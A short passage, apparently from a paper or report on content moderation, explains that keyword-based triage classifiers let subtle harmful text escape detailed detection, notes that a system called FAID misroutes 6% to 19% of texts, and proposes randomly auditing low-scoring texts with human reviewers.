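If a fast classifier that relies on alarming words chooses which texts go to the detailed detector, it will give most subtle harm a low score, and those texts will never reach the detailed detector. FAID avoids this by sorting texts according to the information they require, but its sorting also depends on a small classifier, which chose the wrong type for 6% to 19% of texts. Platforms could limit the damage by sending a random sample of low-scoring texts to the detailed detector and to human reviewers. This would catch only a small share of the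 missed harm, but it would show how much there is and which groups it targets.
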